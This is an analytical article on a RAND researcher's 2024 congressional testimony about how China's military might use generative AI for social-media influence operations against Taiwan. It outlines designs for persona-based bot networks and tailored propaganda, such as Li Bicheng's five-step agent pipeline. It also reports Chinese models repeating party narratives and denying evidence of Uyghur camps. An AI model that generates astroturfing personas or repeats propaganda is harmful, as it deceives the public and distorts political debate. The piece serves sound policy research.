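# Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga's 2024 testimony on generative AI and Chinese military influence operations

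## The testimony and the Chinese military doctrine it describes

On 1 February 2024 Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga, a policy researcher at the American think tank RAND, testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission about how China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), might use generative AI to manipulate social media. Generative AI models produce text, images, audio or video on request; the best known, ChatGPT, had been released fourteen months earlier. The PLA answers to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), not to the Chinese state. Beauchamp-Mustafaga focused on its part in cyber-enabled influence operations, which are organised online efforts to change what people believe or do, mostly through covert activity on social media.

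Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in October 2000. The Commission holds hearings, reports to Congress every year and recommends policy. Commissioners Jacob Helberg and Michael Wessel chaired the hearing at which Beauchamp-Mustafaga testified. Its transcript, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), covers three panels: Chinese information technology products in the United States, military AI and quantum technology, and commercial technology. Beauchamp-Mustafaga sat on the military panel with Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, who discussed AI on the battlefield, and the RAND physicist Edward Parker, who discussed quantum technology. Beauchamp-Mustafaga had once worked on the Commission's staff but had never testified before it. He had also edited *China Brief*, the Jamestown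 Foundation journal that published much of his earlier work on this subject. He testified on his own behalf, not RAND's.

### The argument

The written testimony, *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2024), argues that the PLA already runs influence operations online, that its researchers see what generative AI could do for such operations, and that it is able to adopt the technology if it chooses to. Beauchamp-Mustafaga acknowledged to the Commission, both in writing and aloud, that he had "no direct evidence" that the PLA had adopted generative AI for this purpose, so his case rests on motive and means.

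Even the claim that the PLA already runs such operations has less public evidence behind it than Beauchamp-Mustafaga's wording suggests. He wrote that "we know" it, but a few pages later he called outsiders' understanding of past PLA efforts very limited, because attribution (establishing which organisation is behind an operation) is so difficult. His two examples both come from Taiwan. In 2016 its government in effect accused the PLA Air Force of disinformation over a photograph of Chinese bombers that seemed to show Taiwan's Jade Mountain close by. In 2018 it blamed the PLA's Strategic Support Force, which then housed the PLA's cyber and psychological warfare units, for interfering in local elections through social media, but it published no specific evidence. He also relied on the Pentagon's 2023 report on the Chinese military. This evidence makes PLA activity likely, but several other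 party and government bodies also run influence operations, and an outsider who finds a network of fake accounts can seldom tell which of them runs it.

### Reading the inputs

He chose his method because of that difficulty. Most researchers work from "outputs", meaning the fake accounts, posts and campaigns that have been caught. He works from "inputs", the concepts, plans and technical preparation that come before a campaign, using what Chinese officers and military engineers publish openly in Chinese. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun (2021) had argued for this approach at length in *Exploring Chinese Military Thinking on Social Media Manipulation Against Taiwan*. They complained that analysts in Taiwan and the West argued over the effect of Chinese disinformation on voters but hardly read the people most likely to be planning it. Some Taiwanese researchers did not even use the PLA's own term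 for the concept behind it.

Writing of this kind can show that an idea is circulating, which institutions are interested in it and what their engineers think they lack, but not that anyone has given an order. An officer who writes in *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, does not set policy, and he may be promoting a concept he favours or describing what he believes the Americans are doing. Much of the 2023 writing on generative AI that Beauchamp-Mustafaga surveyed was about an American threat. Counting articles can also mislead, because he found that two of his sources had reappeared with the same text in a second journal within a few months. A secret programme may leave no published trace.

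Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun handled these limits unevenly. They found a 2011 article from a PLA-tied broadcasting company, full of advice on using social media against Taiwan that Chinese propagandists later seemed to follow, and rightly conceded that nobody could know how much influence it had had. They were less careful with a 2017 article in which a graduate student at a PLA political college explained how to pass for a local on Taiwanese forums, down to sentence structure and vocabulary. They inferred from it that the goal of manipulating those forums was "so pervasive" that even a student could help, but the article might equally reflect one student's interest in the topic.

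Other researchers rely on the same material. A study published by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, *中国人民解放軍が想定する認知域作戦の特徴* (roughly, "Features of the cognitive domain operations envisaged by the PLA"), draws mainly on *PLA Daily* and other leading Chinese newspapers from July 2019 onward. When such studies agree with Beauchamp-Mustafaga, the agreement has some value, but it doesn't independently confirm what the PLA does.

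### From the Three Warfares to the cognitive domain

The Chinese military doctrine Beauchamp-Mustafaga described to the Commission begins with the Three Warfares, which he dated to the mid-2000s. Psychological warfare targets an opponent's will and judgement, public opinion warfare works through the media, and legal warfare uses law to justify one's own side and constrain the other. Online influence fell mostly under public opinion warfare.

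He says the PLA has increasingly used another concept, cognitive domain operations, for this work since the late 2010s. The Three Warfares sort influence by the instrument used, while the newer concept treats the mind as a place where fighting happens. Military theorists had long divided war into land, sea and air, and added space and cyber in the 1990s. The newer scheme divides it into physical, informational and cognitive domains. *Cognitive Domain Operations* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2019) quotes at length Zeng Huafeng, a leading PLA theorist, who placed feelings, perception, understanding, beliefs and values in the cognitive domain, along with the decisions people reach by reasoning.

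The argument for putting this domain first starts from PLA theorists' view of modern war as a contest between systems, in which each side tries to disable the other's system without having to destroy all its forces. A war that stops short of total destruction ends when one side decides to accept defeat. Because that decision is made in people's minds, the mind is the real target, and everything else, including missiles, is a means of influencing it.

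His account of where the idea came from has shifted in emphasis. In 2019 he called the concept "largely inspired" by American military thinking. The vocabulary does go back to a 2001 Pentagon report to Congress on "network centric warfare", as the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body, also notes. The first Chinese writings, around 2005, dealt with how commanders think in wartime and paid the internet little attention. In his testimony to the Commission, he gave more weight to Chinese fears of unrest at home. He wrote that PLA researchers often credit the Americans with the idea, but that "in reality" their interest is about keeping the CCP in power, the PLA's first duty. The 2009 protests in Iran had alerted them to social media, and the Arab Spring, in which crowds organised partly online brought down authoritarian governments, persuaded them that it was a threat.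 From about 2013 PLA authors wrote of "national cognitive security" and how to defend it. By 2016 some were writing about foreign populations as targets in peacetime.

The two accounts are largely compatible, since an army can borrow a rival's vocabulary for its own reasons, and the 2019 article already mentioned the Arab Spring. The later emphasis matters in practice because, if the PLA's interest comes from fear for the regime, American information operations strengthen it. Beauchamp-Mustafaga told Commissioner Aaron Friedberg that his concern with these writings was that some authors presented Chinese operations as tit-for-tat retaliation.

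Cognitive domain operations also cover much more than social media. He listed four aspects:

- "reading the brain", or working out how others think;
- "controlling the brain", or influencing and perhaps directing what an adversary thinks and does;
- "resembling the brain", or designing better computers on the model of the human brain;
- "strengthening the brain", or improving the thinking and performance of one's own people.

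Designing computers and improving one's own troops have little to do with persuading foreigners online. Friedberg asked whether "controlling the brain" was just a figure of speech. Beauchamp-Mustafaga answered that some of the PLA discussion was futuristic and some was concrete, citing laser and acoustic weapons that make soldiers uncomfortable enough to give up as concrete examples. The phrase can refer to fake accounts, a directed-energy weapon, or speculation about brain science.

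The PLA had not settled its terms either. Its standard military dictionary dates from 2011, before "cognitive warfare", "cognitive deterrence" and similar terms became popular, so none of them had an official definition. In 2018, researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology had divided the field differently, into six technologies, including subliminal messaging and measuring an enemy's psychological state. In 2019, Beauchamp-Mustafaga had taken the inconsistent terminology as a sign that the PLA was at an early stage.

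### Base 311 and its 2018 article

Base 311, also known as Unit 61716, connects this theory to practice. It was the PLA's only publicly known operational unit dedicated to influence operations, and has traditionally targeted Taiwan by radio. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun traced how its view of social media changed through articles by people at its broadcasting arms. In 2014 these writers still treated Facebook and Twitter as a support for radio propaganda. In 2015 they studied how Ko Wen-je had used social media to win the Taipei mayoralty, and concluded that the internet had been the "fuse" for the Sunflower Movement, the Taiwanese protests against a trade agreement with China. After the Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing regards as separatist, won the presidency in January 2016, they called for "online public opinion intervention".

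The testimony's account of doctrine relies most on an October 2018 article in the journal *National Defense Technology*. In it, engineers from Base 311 and the National University of Defense Technology discussed the equipment that cognitive domain operations would need. They named Facebook, Twitter and LINE, a messaging service popular in Taiwan, as platforms to investigate. They wanted synthetic voices made with deep learning, big-data analysis of users' moods and faster ways of releasing propaganda on social platforms. They suggested buying or leasing some of this from outside while "ensuring secrecy". They also complained that the PLA had done "little research" on technology for the mainstream networks.

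Taiwan voted the following month. Beauchamp-Mustafaga told the Commission that the paper likely reflected PLA preparations for interfering in that election, citing Taiwan's later accusations, the unit's long focus on the island, and the choice of platforms. The paper is strong evidence of intent because people from the operational unit, rather than newspaper theorists, described what they needed to manipulate named foreign platforms. It is weaker evidence of interference in the election. The draft dates from May 2018, when the unit was still lamenting how little research existed on the tools it wanted, so it is unlikely to have had them by November, though it could have interfered with cruder ones. In 2021, he and Drun had written more cautiously that the PLA prepared for such a campaign and "may have executed" it.

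### "Not yet the official PLA view"

How far has the PLA as an institution accepted all this? Beauchamp-Mustafaga gave the Commission two answers that do not match.

In his written testimony, Beauchamp-Mustafaga attributed the claim that the cognitive domain is the new focus of warfare to "a group of PLA researchers", many of them specialists in influence, and added that it was "not yet the official PLA view". As a counter-example, he cited the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's National Defense University, which lists space, networks, the deep sea, the polar regions, biology and intelligence as new domains of war, but not the cognitive domain. In his opening statement, he also said that the whole three-domain scheme was "not yet formally PLA doctrine".

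Helberg later asked whether the PLA counts cognitive warfare as a domain of war, alongside land, sea, air and space. Beauchamp-Mustafaga answered "Yes" after Helberg had asked the witnesses to be as brief as possible.

The two can be reconciled if the written caution is read strictly, as covering only the belief that the mind has become the main domain and not the weaker belief that it is a domain. But the opening statement and the textbook cover the weaker belief too. The question was also muddled, since cognitive warfare is an activity and a domain is where it takes place. With a little more time, an expert might have answered that many PLA writers call the mind a domain but the official texts don't yet.

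The short answer, "Yes", agreed with Baughman and Singer (2023), who had written a few months earlier in *China's Social-Media Attacks Are Part of a Larger 'Cognitive Warfare' Campaign* that the PLA puts cognitive warfare on a par with air, sea and space. Beauchamp-Mustafaga's 2023 RAND report, in a passage that appears in The Cipher Brief's *China's Information Operations Are Heating Up*, had mentioned Chinese assessments that the cognitive domain "will be" a key domain of future warfare, which is a forecast. The written version of his answer deserves more trust than the "Yes" because it includes a counter-example that anyone can check. Near the end of the session, he told Helberg that "we're really at the beginning of our understanding of this idea".

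### What has changed since

China dissolved the Strategic Support Force on 19 April 2024, eleven weeks after the hearing. According to Costello's *The Cyberspace Force* (2025), a Cyberspace Force, an Information Support Force and an Aerospace Force replaced it, all directly under the Central Military Commission, the highest body in the Chinese military.

Base 311 has probably gone to the Cyberspace Force, though this is an inference. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *A Disturbance in the Force*, the old force's Network Systems Department had "reportedly inherited" the base, and the China Aerospace Studies Institute says that department became the Cyberspace Force. Costello uses recruitment notices and procurement documents to place psychological warfare in the Cyberspace Force's new Cyberspace Operations Base, alongside offensive cyber operations and electronic warfare. He lists units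 for the base's other branches but none for psychological warfare. If the inference is right, the people who write propaganda aimed at Taiwan now share a command with the people who break into networks, much as they did before 2024.

The Pentagon's description of cognitive domain operations has hardly changed. Beauchamp-Mustafaga quoted the 2023 edition of its annual report on the Chinese military, which described them as a blend of psychological warfare and cyber operations. Their likely purposes were to deter the United States or others from entering a future conflict, and to shape perceptions or polarise a society. Class FM's *China counting on cyber-psychological cocktail to expand dominance* quotes nearly the same sentence about purposes, probably from the 2024 edition. The latest edition, released on 23 December 2025, concentrates on new developments and omits general background, according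 to *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (Erickson, 2025), so the earlier editions remain the better guide to the Pentagon's definition. The 2025 edition does describe Beijing's aim to gain "dominance in the information domain", in a passage quoted in Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025). It also lists "information campaigns" among the military uses of AI in which China invested during 2024, according to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*.

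The most interesting new evidence on doctrine comes from *Total War on Taipei* (Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2026), which analyses a March 2025 article from *Military Art*, a PLA theory journal that the Central Military Commission oversees and that officially circulates only inside the military. The article, by two writers from the Academy of Military Science and one from a People's Armed Police college, proposes taking a city that is plainly Taipei by blockade, precision strikes and cognitive attack. It turns the older argument about surrender as a decision into a plan with targets. The cognitive attack includes deepfakes and separate messages for soldiers and civilians, and aims to make the city give up before China has to destroy it.

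It is also a better kind of source than most of those behind the 2024 testimony, because officers writing for a closed readership have less reason to posture. Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga take the piece seriously because of who controls the journal, what posts the authors hold and how closely the plan follows official strategy. Even so, they call it "not yet doctrine" and write that details on cognitive domain operations "remain sparse". They suggest that the plan's appearance in exercises aimed at Taiwan and continued spending on the cognitive capabilities its authors have in mind would be signs that the wider PLA has adopted it.

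## What generative AI would change in influence operations

To explain what generative AI would add to the PLA's methods of influencing people online, Beauchamp-Mustafaga drew on a paper he had co-written at RAND, published five months before the hearing. *The Rise of Generative AI and the Coming Era of Social Media* (Marcellino, Beauchamp-Mustafaga et al., 2023) divides social media manipulation into three generations, according to the technology used to create the content.

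In generation 1.0, the fake accounts were simple social bots, which are accounts that software runs wholly or partly. People wrote most of the text these bots posted. The bots posted continuously and could not hold a conversation, so they were easy to spot. In generation 2.0, early machine learning improved both the accounts and what they posted. Bots posted at roughly the hours a person would, filled out their profiles with material from the web and held brief conversations. This generation also included deepfakes, which are synthetic video or audio of real people. One from 2022 seemed to show Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, telling his troops to surrender. In generation 3.0, generative AI writes the posts, makes the pictures and answers the replies.

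Before generative AI, operators of influence networks had to choose between convincing posts and cheap ones. Convincing posts required writers who knew the language and its slang, and more accounts required more writers. Cheap posts repeated one another, which often exposed the network. Marcellino and colleagues argue that generative AI largely removes this trade-off between authenticity and labour. The system costs money to set up, but adding accounts afterwards costs little.

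They conclude that the main advance lies in the "plausibility of the messenger rather than the message". They consider a better-written lie only a small improvement, and worry more about an invented person who chats about last week's game, posts pictures of the family dog, gets the jokes and occasionally gives a political opinion. Thousands of these fake accounts could make an opinion look common even if no single post persuaded anyone. They expect this tactic, known as astroturfing, to change most.

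In 2018, researchers from Base 311, the PLA's influence unit, wrote what Marcellino and colleagues take to be a guide to manipulating Facebook. It recommended joining existing communities, discussing harmless topics without drawing attention, and introducing the political message when the time was right. Doing this by hand takes fluent and patient staff, and PLA researchers routinely complain that they have too few people who speak foreign languages and understand other cultures. China's internet censorship has made the shortage worse by cutting its propagandists off from the societies they are supposed to imitate.

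Beauchamp-Mustafaga described the change as a move from targeted to tailored operations. Targeted operations reach a chosen audience, and tailored ones also fit the content to that audience. Social media had made targeting possible, but tailoring remained expensive because each version needed someone who could write for its audience. A language model can write these versions instead. The RAND paper estimated that a hundred labelled examples might be enough to teach a model to imitate a particular group or person.

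Marcellino and colleagues admit most of the gaps in the argument. They do not know how much a labour shortage had held back Chinese operations against Taiwan. If the problem was that Beijing misjudged what Taiwanese people care about, or that its propagandists were afraid to depart from the party line, using AI to write helps less. They also expect the process of acquiring fake accounts to stay the same, and they concede that nobody knows how much effect even convincing campaigns have.

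### What PLA authors wrote

The PLA seems to have given ChatGPT little attention until March 2023, four months after its release. In the articles that followed, Beauchamp-Mustafaga found three main uses of generative AI in influence operations: large networks of social bots, publicly available models with a built-in bias, and attacks on popular support for enemy leaders.

In April 2023, a leading researcher at the 28th Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group, which provides command systems to the PLA, co-wrote an article on ChatGPT and military security. It argued that bots built on ChatGPT could answer other users and keep up long conversations. Given personalities and political leanings, they could "become invisible on the Internet" and work better than human astroturfers. Marcellino and colleagues cite a *PLA Daily* article from the same year that favored language models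 over deepfakes for this purpose because a model can learn how a person talks and then pass for that person. RAND makes a similar point about the messenger.

PLA authors had called for bots before they took an interest in ChatGPT. A 2022 article in the journal *Military Correspondent* said the PLA "must have the courage to use social bots" to drown the enemy's social networks. It presented this as a response to Western countries that "smear and attack" China. Beauchamp-Mustafaga counted at least two articles that openly urged the PLA to adopt bots.

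His evidence for biased models is weaker. In his opening statement, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's transcript, he listed "producing intentionally biased publicly available models" among the uses that PLA researchers discuss. His written testimony shows that they were mostly discussing the danger that ChatGPT, trained on Western data, would spread everywhere and slowly change how its users think. He found no PLA article calling on Beijing to build its own pro-CCP model. He raised that possibility himself, reasoning that Chinese censorship rules would push any public Chinese model towards the party's narratives anyway.

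A July 2023 article by Zhang Guangsheng said that generative AI can forge a politician's appearance, voice and expressions. Zhang called "precision attacks against political targets" part of the general trend of hybrid warfare, citing an alleged American effort to "demonize" Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela. PLA authors have an older term for such attacks, "public opinion decapitation", and regard them as a common American tactic, used in the wars against Iraq and Libya.

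Two further ideas come from a June 2023 article in *Military Digest* by Chen Changxiao and three co-authors. "Precision cognitive attacks" would use big data to profile each user's preferences, then create and deliver content to match, down to small groups or individuals. "Information cocoons" are closed circles in which people see only content that suits them. An attacker can create or strengthen them to weaken mainstream values and divide a society. Doing this used to be costly and relied on topics that were already trending, which made it easy to identify. Chen and colleagues thought ChatGPT would make it cheaper and less visible.

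The same article is a main source for the warning about ChatGPT's slow influence on its users. It is also Beauchamp-Mustafaga's clearest example of PLA authors discussing generative AI as an offensive tool, since it argues that the technology makes offensive cognitive domain operations easier, quicker and broader. Much of the survey therefore depends on four authors who understood the technology imprecisely. They credited ChatGPT with improving deepfakes, although in June 2023 it produced only text. They also credited it with delivering content to chosen people, which depends on social media platforms and on whoever holds data about their users.

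Commissioner Wessel asked about that data, and about TikTok in particular. Beauchamp-Mustafaga answered that the PLA talks a lot about data, but that he had seen little in its writings about TikTok or location data. He said outsiders could hardly judge how good the PLA's data was or how well the PLA used it. Marcellino and colleagues found PLA specialists in information warfare complaining that their organisations don't share data internally.

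Some PLA authors were cautious about the technology. Hu Xiaofeng, a well-known PLA researcher, wrote in March 2023 that people should neither underestimate nor overestimate it. He named training data, human trust in the models and their lack of transparency as problems. A *PLA Daily* article on science fiction writing added that models invent facts and miss cultural symbols, historical allusions and puns. Invented facts are a smaller problem for a propagandist than for a staff officer, but missed allusions matter more because they can expose someone who is pretending to be a local. Beauchamp-Mustafaga replied that the PLA's own language skills were so poor that generative AI would "almost certainly" improve on them.

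### Fear, projection and retaliation

Beauchamp-Mustafaga argued that PLA writing normally focuses on an American threat and that this focus should not be "exculpatory", since an officer who describes a threat in detail has at least understood the capability. That is fair, but it makes his reading hard to disprove, because calls for Chinese bots and warnings about American ones both count as evidence of Chinese interest.

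Zhang's article reflected this deep fear, claiming that the US government was working on an "influence machine" that would combine machine-written content, personal targeting and mass distribution to subvert other countries from within. Such claims can draw on some real events. In 2022 the American press reported that the Pentagon was reviewing its own clandestine psychological operations, and PLA authors often retell such reports. PLA authors may also have feared falling behind. The April 2023 article on ChatGPT and military security put Chinese companies two to three years behind ChatGPT. That gap has since narrowed. The *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), from the US government's standards institute, NIST, puts the best Chinese model NIST has tested about eight months behind the American frontier.

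Commissioner Friedberg asked what the CCP was afraid of, and whether the fear was genuine or a projection of what the Chinese would like to do themselves. Beauchamp-Mustafaga called the fear an "underappreciated aspect of CCP thinking". He said Beijing had at some point blamed the United States for nearly every domestic crisis, including Tiananmen and the Hong Kong protests, and that its foreign ministry had published long lists of alleged American activity. He added that Americans needed to understand this view even if they did not agree with it.

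Beauchamp-Mustafaga never said whether the fear was real or projected, and his examples fit both. The RAND paper was blunter and described the paranoia as partly deliberate, because the party draws power from a constant search for enemies. He was troubled by tit-for-tat reasoning, which treats Chinese operations as a justified response to American ones. In its 2023 report, the Pentagon had likewise said that Beijing regards its operations against perceived subversion as defensive. According to Marcellino and colleagues, Chinese intelligence analysts who favoured interfering in foreign elections made the same argument.

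Sincere and cynical officers can both use this reasoning, so the danger he described doesn't depend on the answer to Friedberg's question. The answer does affect the remedy, because American restraint might calm an officer who believes in the threat but wouldn't deter one who only needs an excuse.

### Seven tactics against Taiwan

The appendix to the testimony takes a table from the RAND paper and applies the argument to seven tactics in Chinese operations against Taiwan.

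| Tactic | Earlier weakness | Forecast with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising: paying influencers to promote a view | Blatant one-off messages gave some of them away | May diminish, because China could make convincing viral content itself |
| Bots for astroturfing | People wrote most of the comments, which limited quality and scale | Likely to increase dramatically, with voices almost indistinguishable from human ones |
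| Cheapfakes: simple edits, or real images in a false context | Easy to identify, and slow enough for Taiwan's government to debunk | May diminish, because realistic fakes become cheap and could overwhelm the government |
| Impersonation | China had to pressure real people into misleading statements, especially confessions | Text in a person's style and false images in bulk, with no need for coercion |
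| Keyword squatting: flooding search results for a term | Too little variety in past campaigns on Xinjiang, which made them easier to detect | The same method, with automated writing |
| Swarming: crowding a discussion with comments | China's "50 Cent Army" of online commentators was inconsistent at avoiding detection and at steering a narrative | Unique comments in bulk |
| Testimonials: personal stories that stir emotion | They appeared on state media and looked scripted | Stories of any length, in the voices of many kinds of people |

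Most of the old weaknesses were flaws that Taiwanese readers or officials noticed. Some were elementary, such as posts in the mainland's simplified characters instead of Taiwan's traditional ones. A language model can avoid such errors when given a few examples, so the forecasts for bots, swarming and keyword squatting seem sound with respect to producing content.

The table's predictions that paid influencers and cheapfakes will diminish are more doubtful. A paid influencer has followers who already trust the speaker, while a new fake account has none, however well written its posts are. If the messenger matters more than the message, as the RAND paper argues, propagandists should still have reason to pay influencers. Cheapfakes may also last. In testimony to a Senate forum, published by Brookings (2023), a witness doubted that propagandists would bother with AI in many cases, since simpler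 or decontextualised clips and images were likely to work just as well.

### What later studies measured

*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas et al., 2025) provides evidence relevant to these forecasts from Taiwan's January 2024 election. It draws on interviews with 35 people in Taiwan, including fact-checkers, journalists and officials, and 37 people in India. The Taiwan fieldwork ended 13 days before Beauchamp-Mustafaga testified. Interviewees had expected deepfakes above all but saw relatively few. Those in Taiwan regarded deception as one part of a wider effort to distort how common certain narratives look online, which closely resembles RAND's account of astroturfing.

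Daepp and colleagues found that AI mainly makes influence operations more efficient by helping them work across languages and media and escape detection. They describe "AIPasta", in which AI rewords one message many times so that it seems to come from many people, and "Precision Propaganda", which fits messages to narrow audiences. This supports the mechanism, but the fact-checkers interviewed could report only what they noticed, so a fake person who fooled everyone would not appear in their accounts. Official counts are also inconclusive. Wang, in *Generative Propaganda Explained*, cites a reported Taiwanese figure of more than 500,000 posts linked to China in early 2025, but that figure combines AI-generated posts with manipulated ones and doesn't measure their effect.

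Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) tested the trade-off between labour and authenticity more directly in *Generative propaganda*, a study of a propaganda site with ties to Russia that had adopted generative AI. Dolan (2025) reports that the site's output rose significantly without its articles becoming less credible or persuasive. Earlier experiments had shown that AI text can persuade. In one that Stanford HAI describes, researchers compared real covert propaganda from Russia or Iran with AI-written articles in a study of 8,221 Americans.

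A real campaign therefore avoided the trade-off between quantity and quality, as RAND had predicted. But both studies tested only articles. Neither tested whether large numbers of fake personas, chatting for months before they turn to politics, change what anyone believes, which is the part of the forecast that worried RAND most.

### The bias in Chinese models

Beauchamp-Mustafaga's prediction that Chinese models would lean towards the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) has held up well. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones and found that DeepSeek's repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives. The rates were fairly low, though. In one dataset, 5% of DeepSeek V3.1's English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones agreed with misleading party talking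 points, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

A later test with more questions found a wider gap between languages, though its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025) found that the answers of this model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A bias designed to win over foreigners should be stronger in foreign languages, so this one looks more like a side effect of domestic censorship. Taiwan is an exception among foreign targets because its people would mostly use the models in Chinese.

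Not every test has found such a gap. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts on around 30 topics. Their English, French and Japanese answers were almost identical to their Mandarin ones. The choice of topics may partly explain why the results differ.

Much of the bias consists of refusals to answer. In a 2026 study summarised by CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, researchers put 145 politically sensitive questions to nine models. The Chinese models refused to answer 30 to 60% of the time, compared with 0 to 3% for the Western ones. A refusal keeps information from users but does little to persuade them. Some answers come closer to propaganda. When Estonia's foreign intelligence service asked DeepSeek about the atrocities in Bucha, Ukraine, the model added unprompted that China "has consistently supported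 peace and dialogue", according to the think tank CEPA.

Systems built on Chinese models may or may not inherit their bias. The Jamestown Foundation reports that a Ugandan chatbot based on Alibaba's Qwen repeats Beijing's preferred narratives about China and softens criticism of Uganda's government. But *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was any evidence of Uyghur detention camps and a model distilled from it that acknowledged the evidence.

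Western models have also absorbed some Chinese propaganda, the reverse of what the PLA authors feared. In a *Nature* paper covered by Fortune (2026), researchers examined Chinese media in an open training dataset and then tested several Claude and GPT models. The models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media at rates from 3% to nearly 10%.

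## Whether the Chinese military has adopted generative AI

Beauchamp-Mustafaga had no direct evidence that the PLA was using generative AI for influence operations, but he argued that it could start whenever it chose. It could download Falcon, an open model, or a leaked version of Meta's LLaMA instead of building its own. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT to users with mainland Chinese internet addresses, but ordinary Chinese users soon got around that restriction, and the PLA almost certainly could too. China also had an estimated 130 language models in development by September 2023.

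The figure of 130 is a count of projects and is little guide to their quality. American models still led, and according to the April 2023 article on ChatGPT and military security, the Chinese defence industry's models were far behind commercial ones. Beauchamp-Mustafaga argued more convincingly that propaganda doesn't need the best model, and wrote that the original ChatGPT would be "more than adequate" for the PLA's basic needs. That argument is stronger now because the best Chinese models have long since overtaken the original ChatGPT.

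Besides a model, an influence operation needs someone to obtain accounts, keep the platforms from deleting them, and decide what each one posts and when. Marcellino and colleagues acknowledged that fitting a general model to a particular task also takes substantial engineering. Beauchamp-Mustafaga used the career of one researcher, Li Bicheng, to show that people around the PLA had thought about the whole process.

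### Li Bicheng's system

Li rose through the PLA's research institutions. In October 2016 he published a model of a system for "online public opinion struggle" in *National Defense Technology*, which published Base 311's equipment wish list two years later. He wanted the PLA to get better at "online information deception" and "online public opinion guidance".

In June 2019 he returned to the problem with two co-authors, one of them from Base 311, which Taiwan's accusations over the 2018 election had just put under suspicion. They complained that automated posts sounded mechanical. The posts took no account of the supposed writer's age, job or personality, so platforms easily identified and deleted them. Their remedy was a software agent that would:

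1. receive a picture of current opinion, and orders, from a command centre;
2. pick a text-generation model to suit the topic, style and emotional tone, and write posts with set character traits;
3. adjust its timing and methods as opinion moved;
4. publish the posts according to a set pattern of behaviour;
5. coordinate with other agents.

A 2020 article presented this as an end-to-end design in which the party's objectives and AI models determine what posts contain and when they appear, and the posts then go out to social media. The technology of the time could not write convincing posts on demand. Marcellino and colleagues credit Li with predicting this capability, which language models later supplied, and thought such models might also help with timing, publishing and coordination.

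Beauchamp-Mustafaga concluded that at least some people in the PLA were "very likely ready to seize on" generative AI and could be working on it out of public view. But according to a footnote in the testimony, Li no longer claims to belong to the PLA and is a professor at Huaqiao University, a civilian institution, though he still writes with PLA researchers and receives PLA money. *Dr. Li Bicheng or How China Learned to Stop Worrying*, a RAND study of his career by Smith, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues, dates his mid-career move to 2016. He therefore seems to have published the 2019 and 2020 designs from outside the military, although the testimony labels the 2020 diagram a "PLA Researcher's Vision".

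The funding and the Base 311 co-author show that the PLA pays for this research and that its influence unit takes part in it, but not that the PLA has ordered the system built. RAND's *The United States Isn't Ready for the New Age of AI-Fueled Disinformation* (2023), a commentary published a few months before the hearing, had gone further and called Li "the ultimate insider".

RAND published its study of Li on 1 October 2024, eight months after the testimony. The study drew on more than 220 Chinese journal articles and more than 20 English conference papers, according to *Chinese Military Aims to Use AI to Boost Disinformation Campaigns* (Yang, 2024). It describes a later, six-step version of Li's process, which runs from gathering information and choosing media to creating "hot spots" of attention and shaping the wider environment. Chinese researchers were also developing a simulated social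 network, built partly from real data, to test whether generated posts moved opinion as intended. The RAND team judged that existing language models were "sufficient" for Li's system and that China "likely has the capacity to operationalize" it.

In 2023, seven years after his first design, Li wrote that automated posting was still inefficient and that China still depended on human labour. By his account, the state did not yet have what he had proposed.

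Press coverage blurred the difference between being able to use generative AI and using it. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the PLA "has already been detected using" ChatGPT with Spamouflage, a long-running pro-Beijing network of fake accounts. The sentences it quotes from the study make weaker claims, attributing the use of open models to "Beijing" and saying only that the PLA has "expressed interest in developing such a capability". Outside investigators have generally connected Spamouflage with China's police, not its military. RAND's *China, AI, and Social Media Manipulation* (2024), a newsletter summary of the study, says only that Li "may be" the military's leading expert on generative AI.

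### Why the evidence was missing

Beauchamp-Mustafaga gave the Commission three possible explanations for the lack of direct evidence. Open sources might not reveal what the PLA was doing, the PLA might be slow to take up a new technology, or it might have decided that generative AI was not worth pursuing.

Beauchamp-Mustafaga's only clue was that researchers from the Strategic Support Force, who would probably have supported such work, had published relatively little on the subject. He took this as a sign that not much was happening, but they would also have published little if the work were secret.

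Political control gave the PLA a reason to hesitate over generative AI. Some Chinese experts had asked ChatGPT where COVID-19 came from, and it had answered "China". Beauchamp-Mustafaga thought that the PLA and other party-state actors might avoid the technology for fear of a political backlash if their own bots posted such answers, or else spend time building politically reliable models that would perform worse. Marcellino and colleagues noted that even China's covert campaigns had mostly repeated the party's domestic propaganda, and that it was unclear whether the party would allow AI-generated unorthodox messages abroad because they worked better.

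The risk of embarrassing answers has since become easier to manage because Chinese companies now release capable models that already avoid many such answers. The second problem remains, since a model confined to the party line will only repeat it more fluently.

Later in the testimony, Beauchamp-Mustafaga assumed that the PLA would use generative AI in its cyber operations, and asked only how quickly and how well. Six pages earlier he had allowed that the PLA might have decided against it, and nothing in between rules that out. His reason was the CCP's general emphasis on AI. That emphasis makes it very likely that the PLA will use generative AI for something, but a military could use it for intelligence and planning and still consider bot networks a waste of money. He also gave no date by which the PLA would adopt it, so a lack of evidence of adoption could not count against his claim.

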